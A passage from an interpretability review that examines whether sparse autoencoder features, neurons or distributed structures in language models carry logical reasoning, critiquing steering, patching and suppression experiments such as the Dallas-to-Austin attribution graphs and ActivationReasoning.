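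The gains may also come partly from helping the model finish its answers. An answer unfinished after 1,024 tokens counted as wrong, and steering shortened the wrong PrOntoQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B by almost ten steps on average, often by cutting repeated checks. As with the step features, the wording changed along with the reasoning. Steering made "so" 18 per cent more common and "since" 7 per cent more common.

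Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, compared 18 kinds of problem, including modus ponens and syllogisms, in six formats such as English, Python and mathematical notation. They extracted 10 directions that distinguish the kinds of problem in any format. They then replaced a model's values along these directions with values from the same kind of problem in another format. The model's ten most likely next tokens stayed 90 to 96 per cent the same, against 44 to 56 per cent when they replaced the whole vector. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because replacing 10 dimensions out of thousands usually changes a vector far less than replacing all of it. The directions show that the model distinguishes the kinds of problem it reads, which is different from showing how it solves them.

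### Symbolic structure spread over many units

A verdict may fit on one line, but the premises need more room because their arrangement matters. If a model represented "If P, then Q" by adding a vector for P to a vector for Q, it would represent "If Q, then P" in exactly the same way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models solve this problem by combining each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. They write the whole structure as

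$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for a filler and its role. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ turn the result into a vector of the model's size.

For example, suppose P is the number 2, Q is the number 5, and the roles "condition" and "result" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). "If P, then Q" becomes (2, 5) and "If Q, then P" becomes (5, 2). If $W$ turns each pair into its sum and its difference, the two rules become (7, −3) and (7, 3). The rules are still distinct, but neither number represents P alone. To replace P with an item whose number is 4 in the first rule, a researcher subtracts P's contribution, (2, 2), and adds (4, 4). The rule changes from (7, −3) to (9, −1), so a single logical edit changes both numbers.

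McCoy and colleagues trained this equation to imitate the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at each of the 25 layers they studied. They then replaced the model's own vectors for each problem with the imitations before it answered. The six tasks covered arithmetic, code, grammar and syllogisms, and the prompt led straight to the final answer. With roles designed for each task, such as "the quantifier in the third candidate conclusion", average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original on every task, including syllogisms, where the original accuracy was 76 per cent. Giving every word the same role worked less well.

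They also edited the model's own vectors by subtracting one combination of filler and role and adding another. Across 31 kinds of edit, covering all six tasks, the model answered as if the input had changed in the intended way 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Editing a word's own token was usually enough to change which word appeared. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well unless they also edited other tokens, so the model seems to spread information about structure across more tokens than information about individual words.

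McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model has a separate feature for each combination, such as "P as the condition", by withholding some combinations when they trained the equation. If each combination had its own unrelated vector, the equation would place the unseen ones no better than chance. It did substantially better than chance on five tasks, but not on arithmetic. For those five, this is good evidence that the model builds combinations from reusable parts, which an SAE with one feature per combination would not reveal.

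The researchers had to choose the roles themselves, and a successful imitation can include more structure than the model uses. More importantly, the equation describes how the premises and candidate conclusions are arranged, but not how GPT-OSS-20b works out which conclusion follows. McCoy and colleagues leave open how later parts of the network process this structure. Their results fit those of Kean and Boix-Adsera if a model spreads the premises over many dimensions and tokens, then reduces them to a single judgement. Neither study traces how the model gets from the premises to the judgement.

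## The view that features supply the propositions

On the fourth view, monosemantic features supply the content of an argument, and the inference happens between them. The inference may happen through connections inside the model, or in a system of logic that people add from outside. For example, to follow the argument "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin", a model needs some way to represent Dallas, Texas and Austin. Concrete concepts like these are the ones for which researchers have the best single-unit candidates. Supporters of this view don't need to find a feature for "if" or for validity.

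Proponents of this view need evidence both that researchers can read the content of an argument from a model's features and that the model uses those features when it reasons.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known evidence for the second claim comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas.

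To find out which, they built a replacement model that uses a transcoder with 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they graphed the active features and how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. They removed the parts that contribute little and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that reaches the answer without the middle step, so the model seems to use both routes.

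Connections alone can carry out an inference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "Austin" feature receives 2 from the Texas features and 2 from the capital-naming features, and that its activation is the total minus 3, or 0 if that is negative. Its activation is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 when either is missing. The feature therefore computes an "and", although no feature in the graph represents "and".

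A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model write something other than a capital.

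The most persuasive test replaced the middle concept. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because many kinds of damage can remove a right answer, but few would produce the specific wrong answer the hypothesis predicts. They also inserted features for places that are not US states, and some of these had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

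The swap does not rule out a simpler explanation. The California features might promote "Sacramento", "Los Angeles" and "Hollywood" by association, and the capital-naming features might then select the only capital among them. Repeating the swap with other questions, such as who governs the state containing Dallas or what its flag looks like, would show whether the model can use the middle concept for any fact about the state.

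Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are typical. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graph can't show how information about Dallas reaches the end of the prompt, which attention-head circuits do cover. "Texas" is a label for a group of features, one of which responds to law and government in Texas. That detail has no role in this question but could matter in another.

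### The same steps in neurons

Transcoder features may not be necessary to see these steps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They first compared neurons with SAE features on a grammar task, in which the model must choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Let $m$ be the model's score for the right form minus its score for the wrong one. They kept a circuit $C$, set everything else to its average activation, and measured

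$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the whole model scores 5, the fully averaged model scores 1, the circuit alone scores 4.8 and the model without the circuit scores 1.2, then faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

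About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures, which is about as few units as an SAE circuit needs. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs largely because they used the MLP layer's output, after a matrix has mixed all the neurons together, rather than the activation of each neuron. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap with SAE circuits. Gemma-2 models gave similar results.

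Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They chose 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups that match those in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, naming a capital, and naming Austin. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the model's top output in the way the group's label suggests.

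Two different models, studied with different units, show the same groups, which is striking. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and they labeled the neurons generously. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one "Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". The other 234 neurons are not part of the explanation.

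Arora and colleagues got a more systematic result from a single neuron, whose description is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions, and in most of them they could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". When the second step is disrupted, the model gives the result of the first, which suggests that the two steps are separate. The neuron also has the same role across many examples, whereas Li and Subramani found that different neurons usually matter for different examples. But all 50 questions have the same form, so the neuron may be specific to that form.

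### Terms and propositions

A premise has to be a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false. "Dallas is in Texas" is a proposition in which "Texas" is only a term. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the Claude research, blurs this difference. It describes the model as activating features for "Dallas is in Texas" and connecting them to the concept that "the capital of Texas is Austin". The labels in the underlying research paper are mostly terms, such as "Dallas" and "Texas".

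In the graph, the fact that Dallas is in Texas corresponds to a connection, which the model learned in training, from the Dallas features to the Texas features. So in the clearest case of this view, the features supply only the terms, and the connections supply the premises and the inference.

This arrangement can't work for premises that appear for the first time in the prompt. A model doesn't learn in training that "if the desk is cool, then it is pink", so it has to put the premise together while reading. A list of active features doesn't record how they fit together, just as it doesn't distinguish "If P, then Q" from "If Q, then P".

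*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about SAEs in general. A few units might represent whole propositions, such as "It is sunny", but a model can't have one for every proposition it might need to represent. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 properties, it would need a million units. More plausibly, a model has representations for "Australia" and "hot" and some way of binding them into "Australia is hot". The paper suggests combining SAEs with probes that detect which concepts are bound together, but says this is a long way off. McCoy and colleagues' tests of fillers and roles fit this picture, since they showed that a model builds most combinations from reusable parts.

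### Turning an activation into a truth value

In the other version of the view, a separate program does the inference. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) read concepts from a model's SAE features, apply logical rules to them, and use the conclusions to steer the model's answer. Each concept has a name, a representation and a threshold.

The representation turns the SAE activations at token $t$ into one score for concept $c$, written $a(c,t)$. Helff and colleagues use three kinds:

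1. A single feature. The score is that feature's activation.
2. Several features. The score is a weighted average of their activations.
3. A decision tree. The score is a probability, which the tree reaches through a series of yes-or-no tests on different features. A tree can require two features together or make an exception. For example, it could count slurs as hate speech except in educational text.

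The first two kinds need tokens labelled as examples or non-examples of the concept. For "bridge", the method picks the feature or features whose average activation rises most on the bridge tokens, the same ranking that Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues used for negation. The tree learns its tests from the same labels.

The threshold $\tau_c$ is the value that gives the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bridge tokens at or above the threshold and the share of other tokens below it. Suppose a threshold of 2 includes 90 of 100 bridge tokens and excludes 950 of 1,000 others. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. If a threshold of 1 includes 98 bridge tokens but excludes only 800 others, its balanced accuracy is 0.89, so the method uses 2. People can also set the threshold by hand.

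The method then computes

$$A(c,t) = \max(a(c,t) - \tau_c,\ 0)$$

and treats the concept as true wherever $A$ is above zero. With a threshold of 14, an activation of 20 leaves 6 and counts as true, while an activation of 10 leaves 0 and doesn't. For a concept such as sarcasm, which may not belong to any one word, the method averages the scores over a whole passage before applying the threshold.

The user supplies the rules, such as "bridge and San Francisco and USA → Golden Gate Bridge", which adds a concept that the user's dictionary lacks. The program applies the rules by forward chaining. It finds every rule whose conditions are all true, adds the conclusions to the list of truths, and repeats until it can add nothing new.

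A concept is "true" here only in the sense that it is present in the text, which is much weaker than a premise. The program doesn't record which city a bridge is in. The sentence "From her flat in San Francisco, USA, she planned a trip to Tower Bridge" contains all three concepts, so the rule would wrongly produce the Golden Gate Bridge.

### A worked derivation

One of the printed PrOntoQA problems has 25 statements about invented categories and asks whether "Alex is not fast" is true. Helff and colleagues give the program these statements as rules, such as "lempus → vumpus". The program can then reason as follows:

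1. Alex is a lempus.
2. Every lempus is a vumpus, so Alex is a vumpus.
3. Every vumpus is a shumpus, so Alex is a shumpus.
4. Every shumpus is an impus, so Alex is an impus.
5. Every impus is a zumpus, so Alex is a zumpus.
6. No zumpus is fast, so Alex is not fast.

Another statement is that every numpus is fast, but the rules do not imply that Alex is a numpus. The answer is "True". Helff and colleagues then add an SAE direction for "True" to the model's residual stream, and the model writes the answer.

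### Results on the reasoning tasks

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of problems. PrOntoQA problems take one, three or five steps. In Rail2Country, which they created, a model reads a description of a train and names the country whose flag has the same colours in the same order. One version names the colours, and the other uses similes such as "painted like a tomato". ProverQA problems use more natural language, and their answers can be true, false or uncertain.

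The table gives accuracy in per cent. Llama and Gemma each have three figures, for the plain model, written reasoning and ActivationReasoning (AR). For written reasoning, an instruction-tuned version of the model wrote out its steps in four attempts, and the most common answer counted.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: plain / written / AR | Gemma-2-9B: plain / written / AR | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
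|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 step | 51.0 / 92.4 / 95.0 | 48.5 / 96.9 / 93.5 | 97.3 | 80.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 3 steps | 50.8 / 83.2 / 95.6 | 47.5 / 76.8 / 93.5 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | 50.3 / 70.5 / 95.3 | 47.9 / 60.4 / 93.5 | 66.4 | 64.4 |
| Rail2Country, named colours | 41.0 / 91.3 / 74.7 | 35.3 / 81.7 / 93.7 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Rail2Country, similes | 29.7 / 83.7 / 62.7 | 25.7 / 81.7 / 86.0 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
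| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 / 75.4 / 92.8 | 39.4 / 81.0 / 94.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| ProverQA, medium | 33.6 / 64.0 / 91.0 | 29.8 / 66.6 / 91.4 | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 / 43.4 / 70.8 | 25.8 / 49.6 / 69.6 | 46.4 | 44.2 |

ActivationReasoning scores far higher than the baselines on the longer PrOntoQA problems and on ProverQA. But GPT-4o does better on one-step problems, and on both versions of Rail2Country, Llama does much better with written reasoning than with ActivationReasoning. Written reasoning uses far more tokens, about 11 million against about 2,000 in one comparison. The baselines are models from 2024 and early 2025, so these gaps may not hold for current models.

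A single raw SAE feature for each colour detected none of the colours in similes such as "like a banana", in either model. The method's combinations of features detected 93.0 per cent in Llama and 91.2 per cent in Gemma, although Gemma's combination for yellow recognised the banana simile only 12 per cent of the time. So the features carry information about a colour that the text never names, but no single feature carries it reliably. The test has only ten similes, and Helff and colleagues chose the colour features on a validation set. If that set contains the same similes, the method may have selected features for tomatoes and rubies rather than for red.

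Rail2Country also shows that reading the concepts correctly doesn't guarantee the right answer. With named colours, the method detected every colour in Llama's activations, yet Llama named the right country only 74.7 per cent of the time. It got all the Romanian trains right and none of the Austrian ones. The mistakes must come from a later stage, most likely from steering the model towards the country's name.

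The printed rules for this task leave out the order of the colours, which is essential. The rule for France is "blue and white and red", and the rule for the Netherlands is "red and white and blue". These conditions are identical in propositional logic because "and" ignores order. With named colours, Gemma still got 100 per cent of the French trains and 95 per cent of the Dutch ones right, so the software must also use the order in which the colours appear. This is another instance of the binding problem, which the software solves here, rather than the features.

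### Safety categories

The fourth test used BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled with 14 kinds of harm, such as drug abuse or privacy violations. The task was to use Llama's features to detect unsafe text. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The raw SAE feature that was most active for each category reached 57.9 per cent, one feature selected by the method reached 73.4 per cent, several features reached 79.2 per cent, and a decision tree reached 83.0 per cent.

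The improvement here comes from better detection. The rules contribute almost nothing, since each has a single step, such as "terrorism → unsafe". The first gain, of 15.5 points, must come from choosing the feature and its threshold more carefully, because both scores use one feature per category.

The later gains count against the idea that each concept has its own feature, at least for abstract concepts. For terrorism, one selected feature scored 52.2 per cent, no better than the raw feature, while the tree reached 86.0. But for hate speech, the tree scored 70.7 per cent, below both several features (79.7) and one feature (74.8). For misinformation, no method scored above 62.0 per cent, probably because the SAE has no features that match the category well.

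### Who does the reasoning

On PrOntoQA, the baseline models had to read the statements about Alex and draw the conclusion themselves. ActivationReasoning gave the rule program those statements in logical form and gave the model only the question. The features therefore had to identify little more than the terms in the question.

Accuracy doesn't fall as the problems get longer because a rule program makes no mistakes in the individual steps, so a five-step problem is no harder for it than a one-step problem. A model that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete a five-step chain without a mistake only 77 per cent of the time. The system's accuracy stays between 93 and 96 per cent, which reflects how well it reads the question and steers the answer.

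Helff and colleagues controlled for the difference in input by giving instruction-tuned versions of the models the same structured rules as text. Accuracy on PrOntoQA stayed between 48 and 51 per cent, which shows that something has to apply the rules, but not that the features matter. Testing that would require running the rule program on a simple keyword search of the question instead of SAE features. A keyword search would probably do just as well on PrOntoQA, where the same invented words appear in the question and the rules. It would fail on the similes without a list of the colours of things such as tomatoes, so the features are useful there.

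Translating a problem into logic can also resolve an uncertainty in the text. In the printed ProverQA example, the text says that any cat that is a good tracker will help its owner, and that Snuggles is a good tracker. It never says that Snuggles is a cat, so a strict reader might answer "uncertain". The logical version drops the condition about cats and applies the rule to everyone, which settles the question.

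The last stage leaves the model even less to do. Helff and colleagues picked the directions for "True" and "False" by hand. For one direction, their steering formula adds a vector whose length is a fixed multiple, $\alpha$, of the length of the model's own vector. On PrOntoQA with Gemma, accuracy on one-step problems depended heavily on that multiple:

| $\alpha$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
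| Accuracy (%) | 32.7 | 75.8 | 93.6 | 78.0 | 34.4 |

The strength of steering doesn't affect the derivation, so logic doesn't explain these changes. At both ends of the range, the model does much worse than it would by guessing between "True" and "False", which suggests that it often writes neither. This table doesn't support Helff and colleagues' description of the method as stable over a broad range of settings. On ProverQA, they used a multiple of 10 for Gemma. If the formula describes what they ran, the added vector was ten times as long as the model's own, and the program's verdict almost entirely replaced what the model had computed.

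ActivationReasoning is therefore good evidence for the first claim, that people can read some of an argument's content from features, especially from several features together. It provides no evidence for the second, because the model never has to use that content to reach a conclusion. One way to test whether it does use the content would be to give it the full PrOntoQA text, without the rule program or the steering, and track the same concept scores. If the model works through the chain itself, the scores for "vumpus", "shumpus" and "impus" should rise in that order before it answers. Replacing "impus" with another category should also change the answer in the way the rules predict, as replacing Texas did for Claude.

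## Whether changing one feature changes the reasoning

The four views differ on what should happen when someone changes a feature while the model is running, whether by amplifying it, removing it, or replacing its activation with the one from another run.

| View | Amplify | Remove | Copy into another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features track steps | The model takes that step more often | The step disappears, whatever words the model uses | The other run gains the step |
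| Features track wording | The words appear more often | The words disappear, but the step can continue in other words | The other run gains the words |
| Circuits or subspaces carry logic | Conclusions barely change | Other components make up for the loss | Little happens unless many components change together |
| Features supply the propositions | The model reasons from a concept that isn't in the text | Conclusions that need the concept fail | The conclusion changes to fit the new concept |

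The predictions about steps and about wording often both hold, because a model that writes "wait" tends to then check its work.

### Copying features between runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features between two runs on the same problem. They used two small base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. One prompt contained three worked examples and then the problem. The other contained only the problem. At the last token of each prompt, they encoded the residual stream at layer 2 with an SAE. If $h^{\text{ex}}$ holds the feature activations with the examples, $h^{\text{plain}}$ holds those without, and $S$ is the set of features to copy, the new activations are

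$$h^{\text{new}}_i = \begin{cases} h^{\text{ex}}_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ h^{\text{plain}}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The SAE's decoder turned the feature activations back into a residual-stream vector, and the later layers ran normally. The researchers then measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

The main comparison involved copying the 20 features whose activations differed most between the runs. In the larger model, this usually made the correct answer more likely. With a larger dictionary, copying only two features raised the correct answer's log-probability by more than 3.2. In the smaller model, the effect varied widely, and copying more features often made the correct answer less likely.

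If these are natural logarithms, a rise of 3.2 multiplies the probability by about 25. An answer with a one-in-a-million probability would rise to about one in 40,000, so the model would still almost never give it. The study measures this probability, not accuracy. Two models are also too few to show that model size affects the result, especially since layer 2 is a third of the way through the smaller model and a sixteenth of the way through the larger one.

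The most interesting result is that, in the larger model, random features often did better than the 20 or so that differed most, with a gain of 4.3 against 1.2 in the example given. Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. That would be evidence against a single feature for reasoning.

I think the SAE's reconstruction error is a simpler explanation for the gain. An SAE never reconstructs a vector perfectly, so passing the residual stream through it changes the model's output even if nobody copies any features. If the baseline is the unmodified run, as the formula for the gain suggests, the measured effect includes this change. That would explain why the gain appears with very few features, soon levels off, and doesn't depend on choosing the right ones. Using the SAE but copying zero features would measure the effect of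 reconstruction error alone, but the published curves start at one feature.

The paper describes the random features inconsistently, which adds to this doubt. In one passage, they are drawn from the full dictionary, which has at least 10,240 entries in the larger model. Most of those would probably be inactive in both runs, so copying them would replace a zero with a zero. In another passage, they are drawn from features that are active with the worked examples. There are also two SAEs, one for each kind of prompt, and entry 12 in one has no particular relation to entry 12 in the other, so the copying makes sense only if the same SAE encoded both runs.

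Even a clean result would have been hard to interpret, because the copied features might represent only what kind of text comes next. The intervention comes before the model has written any reasoning. At that point, a base model given three solved problems can predict that a solution comes next, while one given only a bare problem may predict another problem or the rest of a web page.

The features are also poor candidates for being monosemantic, although the paper calls them monosemantic. GPT-3.5 described 50 features for each kind of prompt, then used the descriptions to predict activations. In the larger model, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without, where 1 would be perfect.

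### Suppressing the most active features

Cheng and colleagues removed features from a model with reasoning training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They compared its normal mode with a mode in which the thinking block stays empty, and trained a separate SAE for each at layer 13. From the SAE for the normal mode, they chose the three features with the highest total activation volume on 40 easy competition problems. For feature $i$ with activation $z_i^{(n)}$ at token $n$, this is

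$$\text{TAV}_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} z_i^{(n)}$$

The measure favours features that are always active. A feature with an activation of 5 at each of 1,000 tokens has a total of 5,000, while one with an activation of 50 at only the 20 tokens where the model corrects itself has a total of 1,000. A high total shows that a feature contributes a lot to the activations, but not that it has anything to do with reasoning.

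The three features were 4416, 8893 and 28634. Cheng and colleagues call feature 4416 a reasoning monitor because it is strongly active in passages such as "Wait, let's see". It is also strongly active in a routine calculation of squares. Among the tokens that activated the top 20 features on easy problems, 6.1 per cent were reasoning words such as "therefore" or "first", compared with 2.9 per cent when the thinking block was empty. The difference is in the expected direction, but most of the tokens were other words, numbers and symbols.

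To suppress a feature, the researchers multiplied its activation by $1 - \alpha$ while the model wrote inside the thinking block, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. An activation of 50, for example, would become 45, 35, 25 or 0. The paper reports only one set of results for each feature and doesn't state which $\alpha$ was used, so readers can't tell whether stronger suppression did more damage.

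| Measure | 28634 suppressed | 4416 suppressed | 8893 suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring phrases, change per 1,000 tokens | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |
| Mathematical notation in LaTeX, change per 1,000 tokens | −40.28 | −35.22 | −29.54 |
| Answers still in a box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Share of words that are distinct | −63% | −37% | −42% |

The changes in phrases and notation are counts per 1,000 tokens, not percentages. The total can rise even when this rate falls, because suppressing feature 4416 also made the text 5.1 times its normal length. Suppose the model normally writes 30 self-monitoring phrases in 1,000 tokens. After a fall of 19.38, it writes 10.62 per 1,000, which is about 54 phrases over 5,100 tokens.

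The same problem affects the evidence that mathematical formatting was damaged. If a model repeats itself for thousands of tokens, its output will have less notation per 1,000 tokens, even if it writes as much notation as before. The missing boxes are better evidence, but a model normally boxes its answer at the end, so a model that got stuck in its thinking block would leave out the box for that reason alone.

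Cheng and colleagues interpret the opposite shifts in self-monitoring as a sign that reasoning depends on a delicate balance between features. But their measure counts 16 phrases, including "wait", "hmm" and "but wait", so a model stuck repeating "wait" would score highly without monitoring anything. Suppressing feature 28634 may have caused this kind of repetition, since it reduced the variety of words by 63 per cent.

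They didn't suppress other features as a control, either random ones or equally active ones, and they give no accuracy figures. Without such a control, the experiment shows only that these features matter for orderly output, which is consistent with all four views.

### Adding steps to a base model

Making a weaker model reason better is more informative than suppressing a feature, because suppression can break a model in many ways. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to turn a base model into its reasoning version by adding directions for different kinds of reasoning step. If this works, the base model could already take those steps, and reasoning training mostly taught it when to take them.

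To find the kinds of step, they averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces and trained very small SAEs on the averages. The taxonomies they selected have 5 to 15 categories, and at most three features can be active for one sentence. A language model then named each category from example sentences.

A person independently named the 15 categories for one model, and the names fully agreed with the language model's for 8 categories, partly for 6 and not at all for 1. The person tended to name the subject ("Calculate physical properties"), while the language model named the step ("Applying Known Formulas"). Both names can fit the same sentences, so the taxonomy doesn't completely separate the kind of step from its content.

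Venhoff and colleagues used the SAE to recognise steps but not to produce them. They reasoned that an SAE is trained to find directions that explain the variation in activations, which aren't necessarily the directions that affect the output. Suppose one direction varies between −10 and 10 with the subject of the sentence, but later layers don't use it. Another varies between −1 and 1 and determines whether the model checks its work. A small SAE would explain far more of the variation by representing the first direction.

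They mention in their appendix that the SAE's directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1. This would also make steering difficult, because adding the direction for one category would be much like adding the direction for any other.

So they trained a new direction for each category in the base model. They ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and found the tokens where the two models would have written different things. The SAE assigned each of these tokens to a category. Training then adjusted the category's direction, along with a small network that sets its strength, until the base model was more likely to write what the reasoning model had written.

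The resulting hybrid model works as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's direction to the base model's residual stream, and the base model writes the token.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closes:

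$$\text{Gap closed} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

For the largest reward-trained model on GSM8K, the base model scores 69.5 per cent, the hybrid 95.5 and the reasoning model 97.2, so the hybrid closes about 94 per cent of the gap (26.0 of 27.7 points). The table shows five of the nine pairs. "Rewards" marks models with reward training, and "traces" marks models trained on another model's written reasoning.

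| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap closed | MATH-500: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Rewards | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 | 71% | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Rewards | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 94% | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Traces | 74.0 / 73.5 / 90.8 | −3% | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 | 6% |
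| R1-Distill-32B | Traces | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 32% | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 29% | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 14% |

Averaged over three benchmarks, the hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the four reward-trained models. It closed much less for the four models trained on traces, where the individual figures average about 8 per cent. The abstract gives 11 per cent for these models, but the average reaches 11 only if QwQ-32B is included.

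Venhoff and colleagues conclude that models trained with rewards mainly learn when to use steps they already know, while models trained on traces learn new ones. They accept that the low figures could also come from a failure to find good directions. If the conclusion is right, it matters for this debate because researchers found many of the reported step features in models trained on R1's traces. It would also fit with Galichin and colleagues' work, which found matches in the base model for only 4 per cent of their features.

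In a well-controlled test on two reward-trained models, the full hybrid closed about 77 per cent of the gap. Random directions of equal length made the base model worse, widening the gap by 28 and 13 per cent. Choosing the category of step at random still closed 20 to 28 per cent. So choosing the right kind of step matters, but roughly a quarter to a third of the gain doesn't depend on it.

Two things make the hybrid's result harder to interpret. The reasoning model remains available throughout and marks every token where it would have written something else. Each direction was also trained to reproduce the reasoning model's words, so it may encode how a step usually begins rather than the step itself. Fang and colleagues' control could test for this by raising the probability of each category's most common words at the same tokens. If that closed as much of the gap, the directions would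 add nothing beyond wording.

### Starting written reasoning with one feature

None of these three studies changed an individual SAE feature and measured whether the model solved more problems. Galichin and colleagues did and found small gains, but they did not test random features for comparison. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of this kind.

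The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct GSM8K problems with two instructions, one to answer directly and one to think step by step. They ranked features by how much their average activation at the first token of the reply differed between the two instructions. They then tested steering with each of the top-ranked features separately on training problems and kept the ones that helped. For this model, they selected feature 8629. In the main test, they told the model to answer directly and amplified the feature only at the first token.

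| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.5 | 17 |
| Direct answer, random features amplified (10 runs) | 26.1 | 29 |
| Direct answer, feature 8629 amplified | 73.3 | 83 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 79.3 | 234 |

Changing one feature at one token produced most of the benefit of asking for written reasoning. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, changing a single feature raised accuracy from 46.7 to 88.8 per cent. The method also raised accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 36.8 to 74.8 per cent. The Qwen and Gemma models needed changes to five or ten features.

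The second stage of selection probably matters. Ma and colleagues chose three steering features by contrast alone, and none raised the model's scores.

### Logic, a trigger or more text

A successful intervention like this one has at least three possible explanations. The feature may represent the logic itself, so that amplifying it supplies part of the inference. It may trigger a helpful behaviour the model already had, such as working through a problem in steps. Or it may make the model write more, which gives any model more computation before it answers. Distinguishing between any two of these explanations requires a separate control experiment.

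Steering a feature may raise accuracy by triggering a reasoning behaviour or just by making the model write more. Nobody has properly tested this for these features by comparing outputs of equal length with and without the behaviour. He and colleagues come close, since their steered model was almost as accurate as the model given a step-by-step instruction and wrote about a third as many tokens. Galichin and colleagues also found a feature that raised accuracy while shortening the traces. Both results show that more text isn't always better, but He and colleagues' steered answers were still five times as long as the direct ones.

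He and colleagues wrote a prompt that would suit this control. It asks the model to restate the problem at length with words such as "First" and "Therefore", do no calculation, and then answer. The feature's activation was even lower with this prompt than with the direct instruction, which is good evidence that a request for step-like wording doesn't activate the feature. The model's accuracy with this prompt would show how much the extra text helps.

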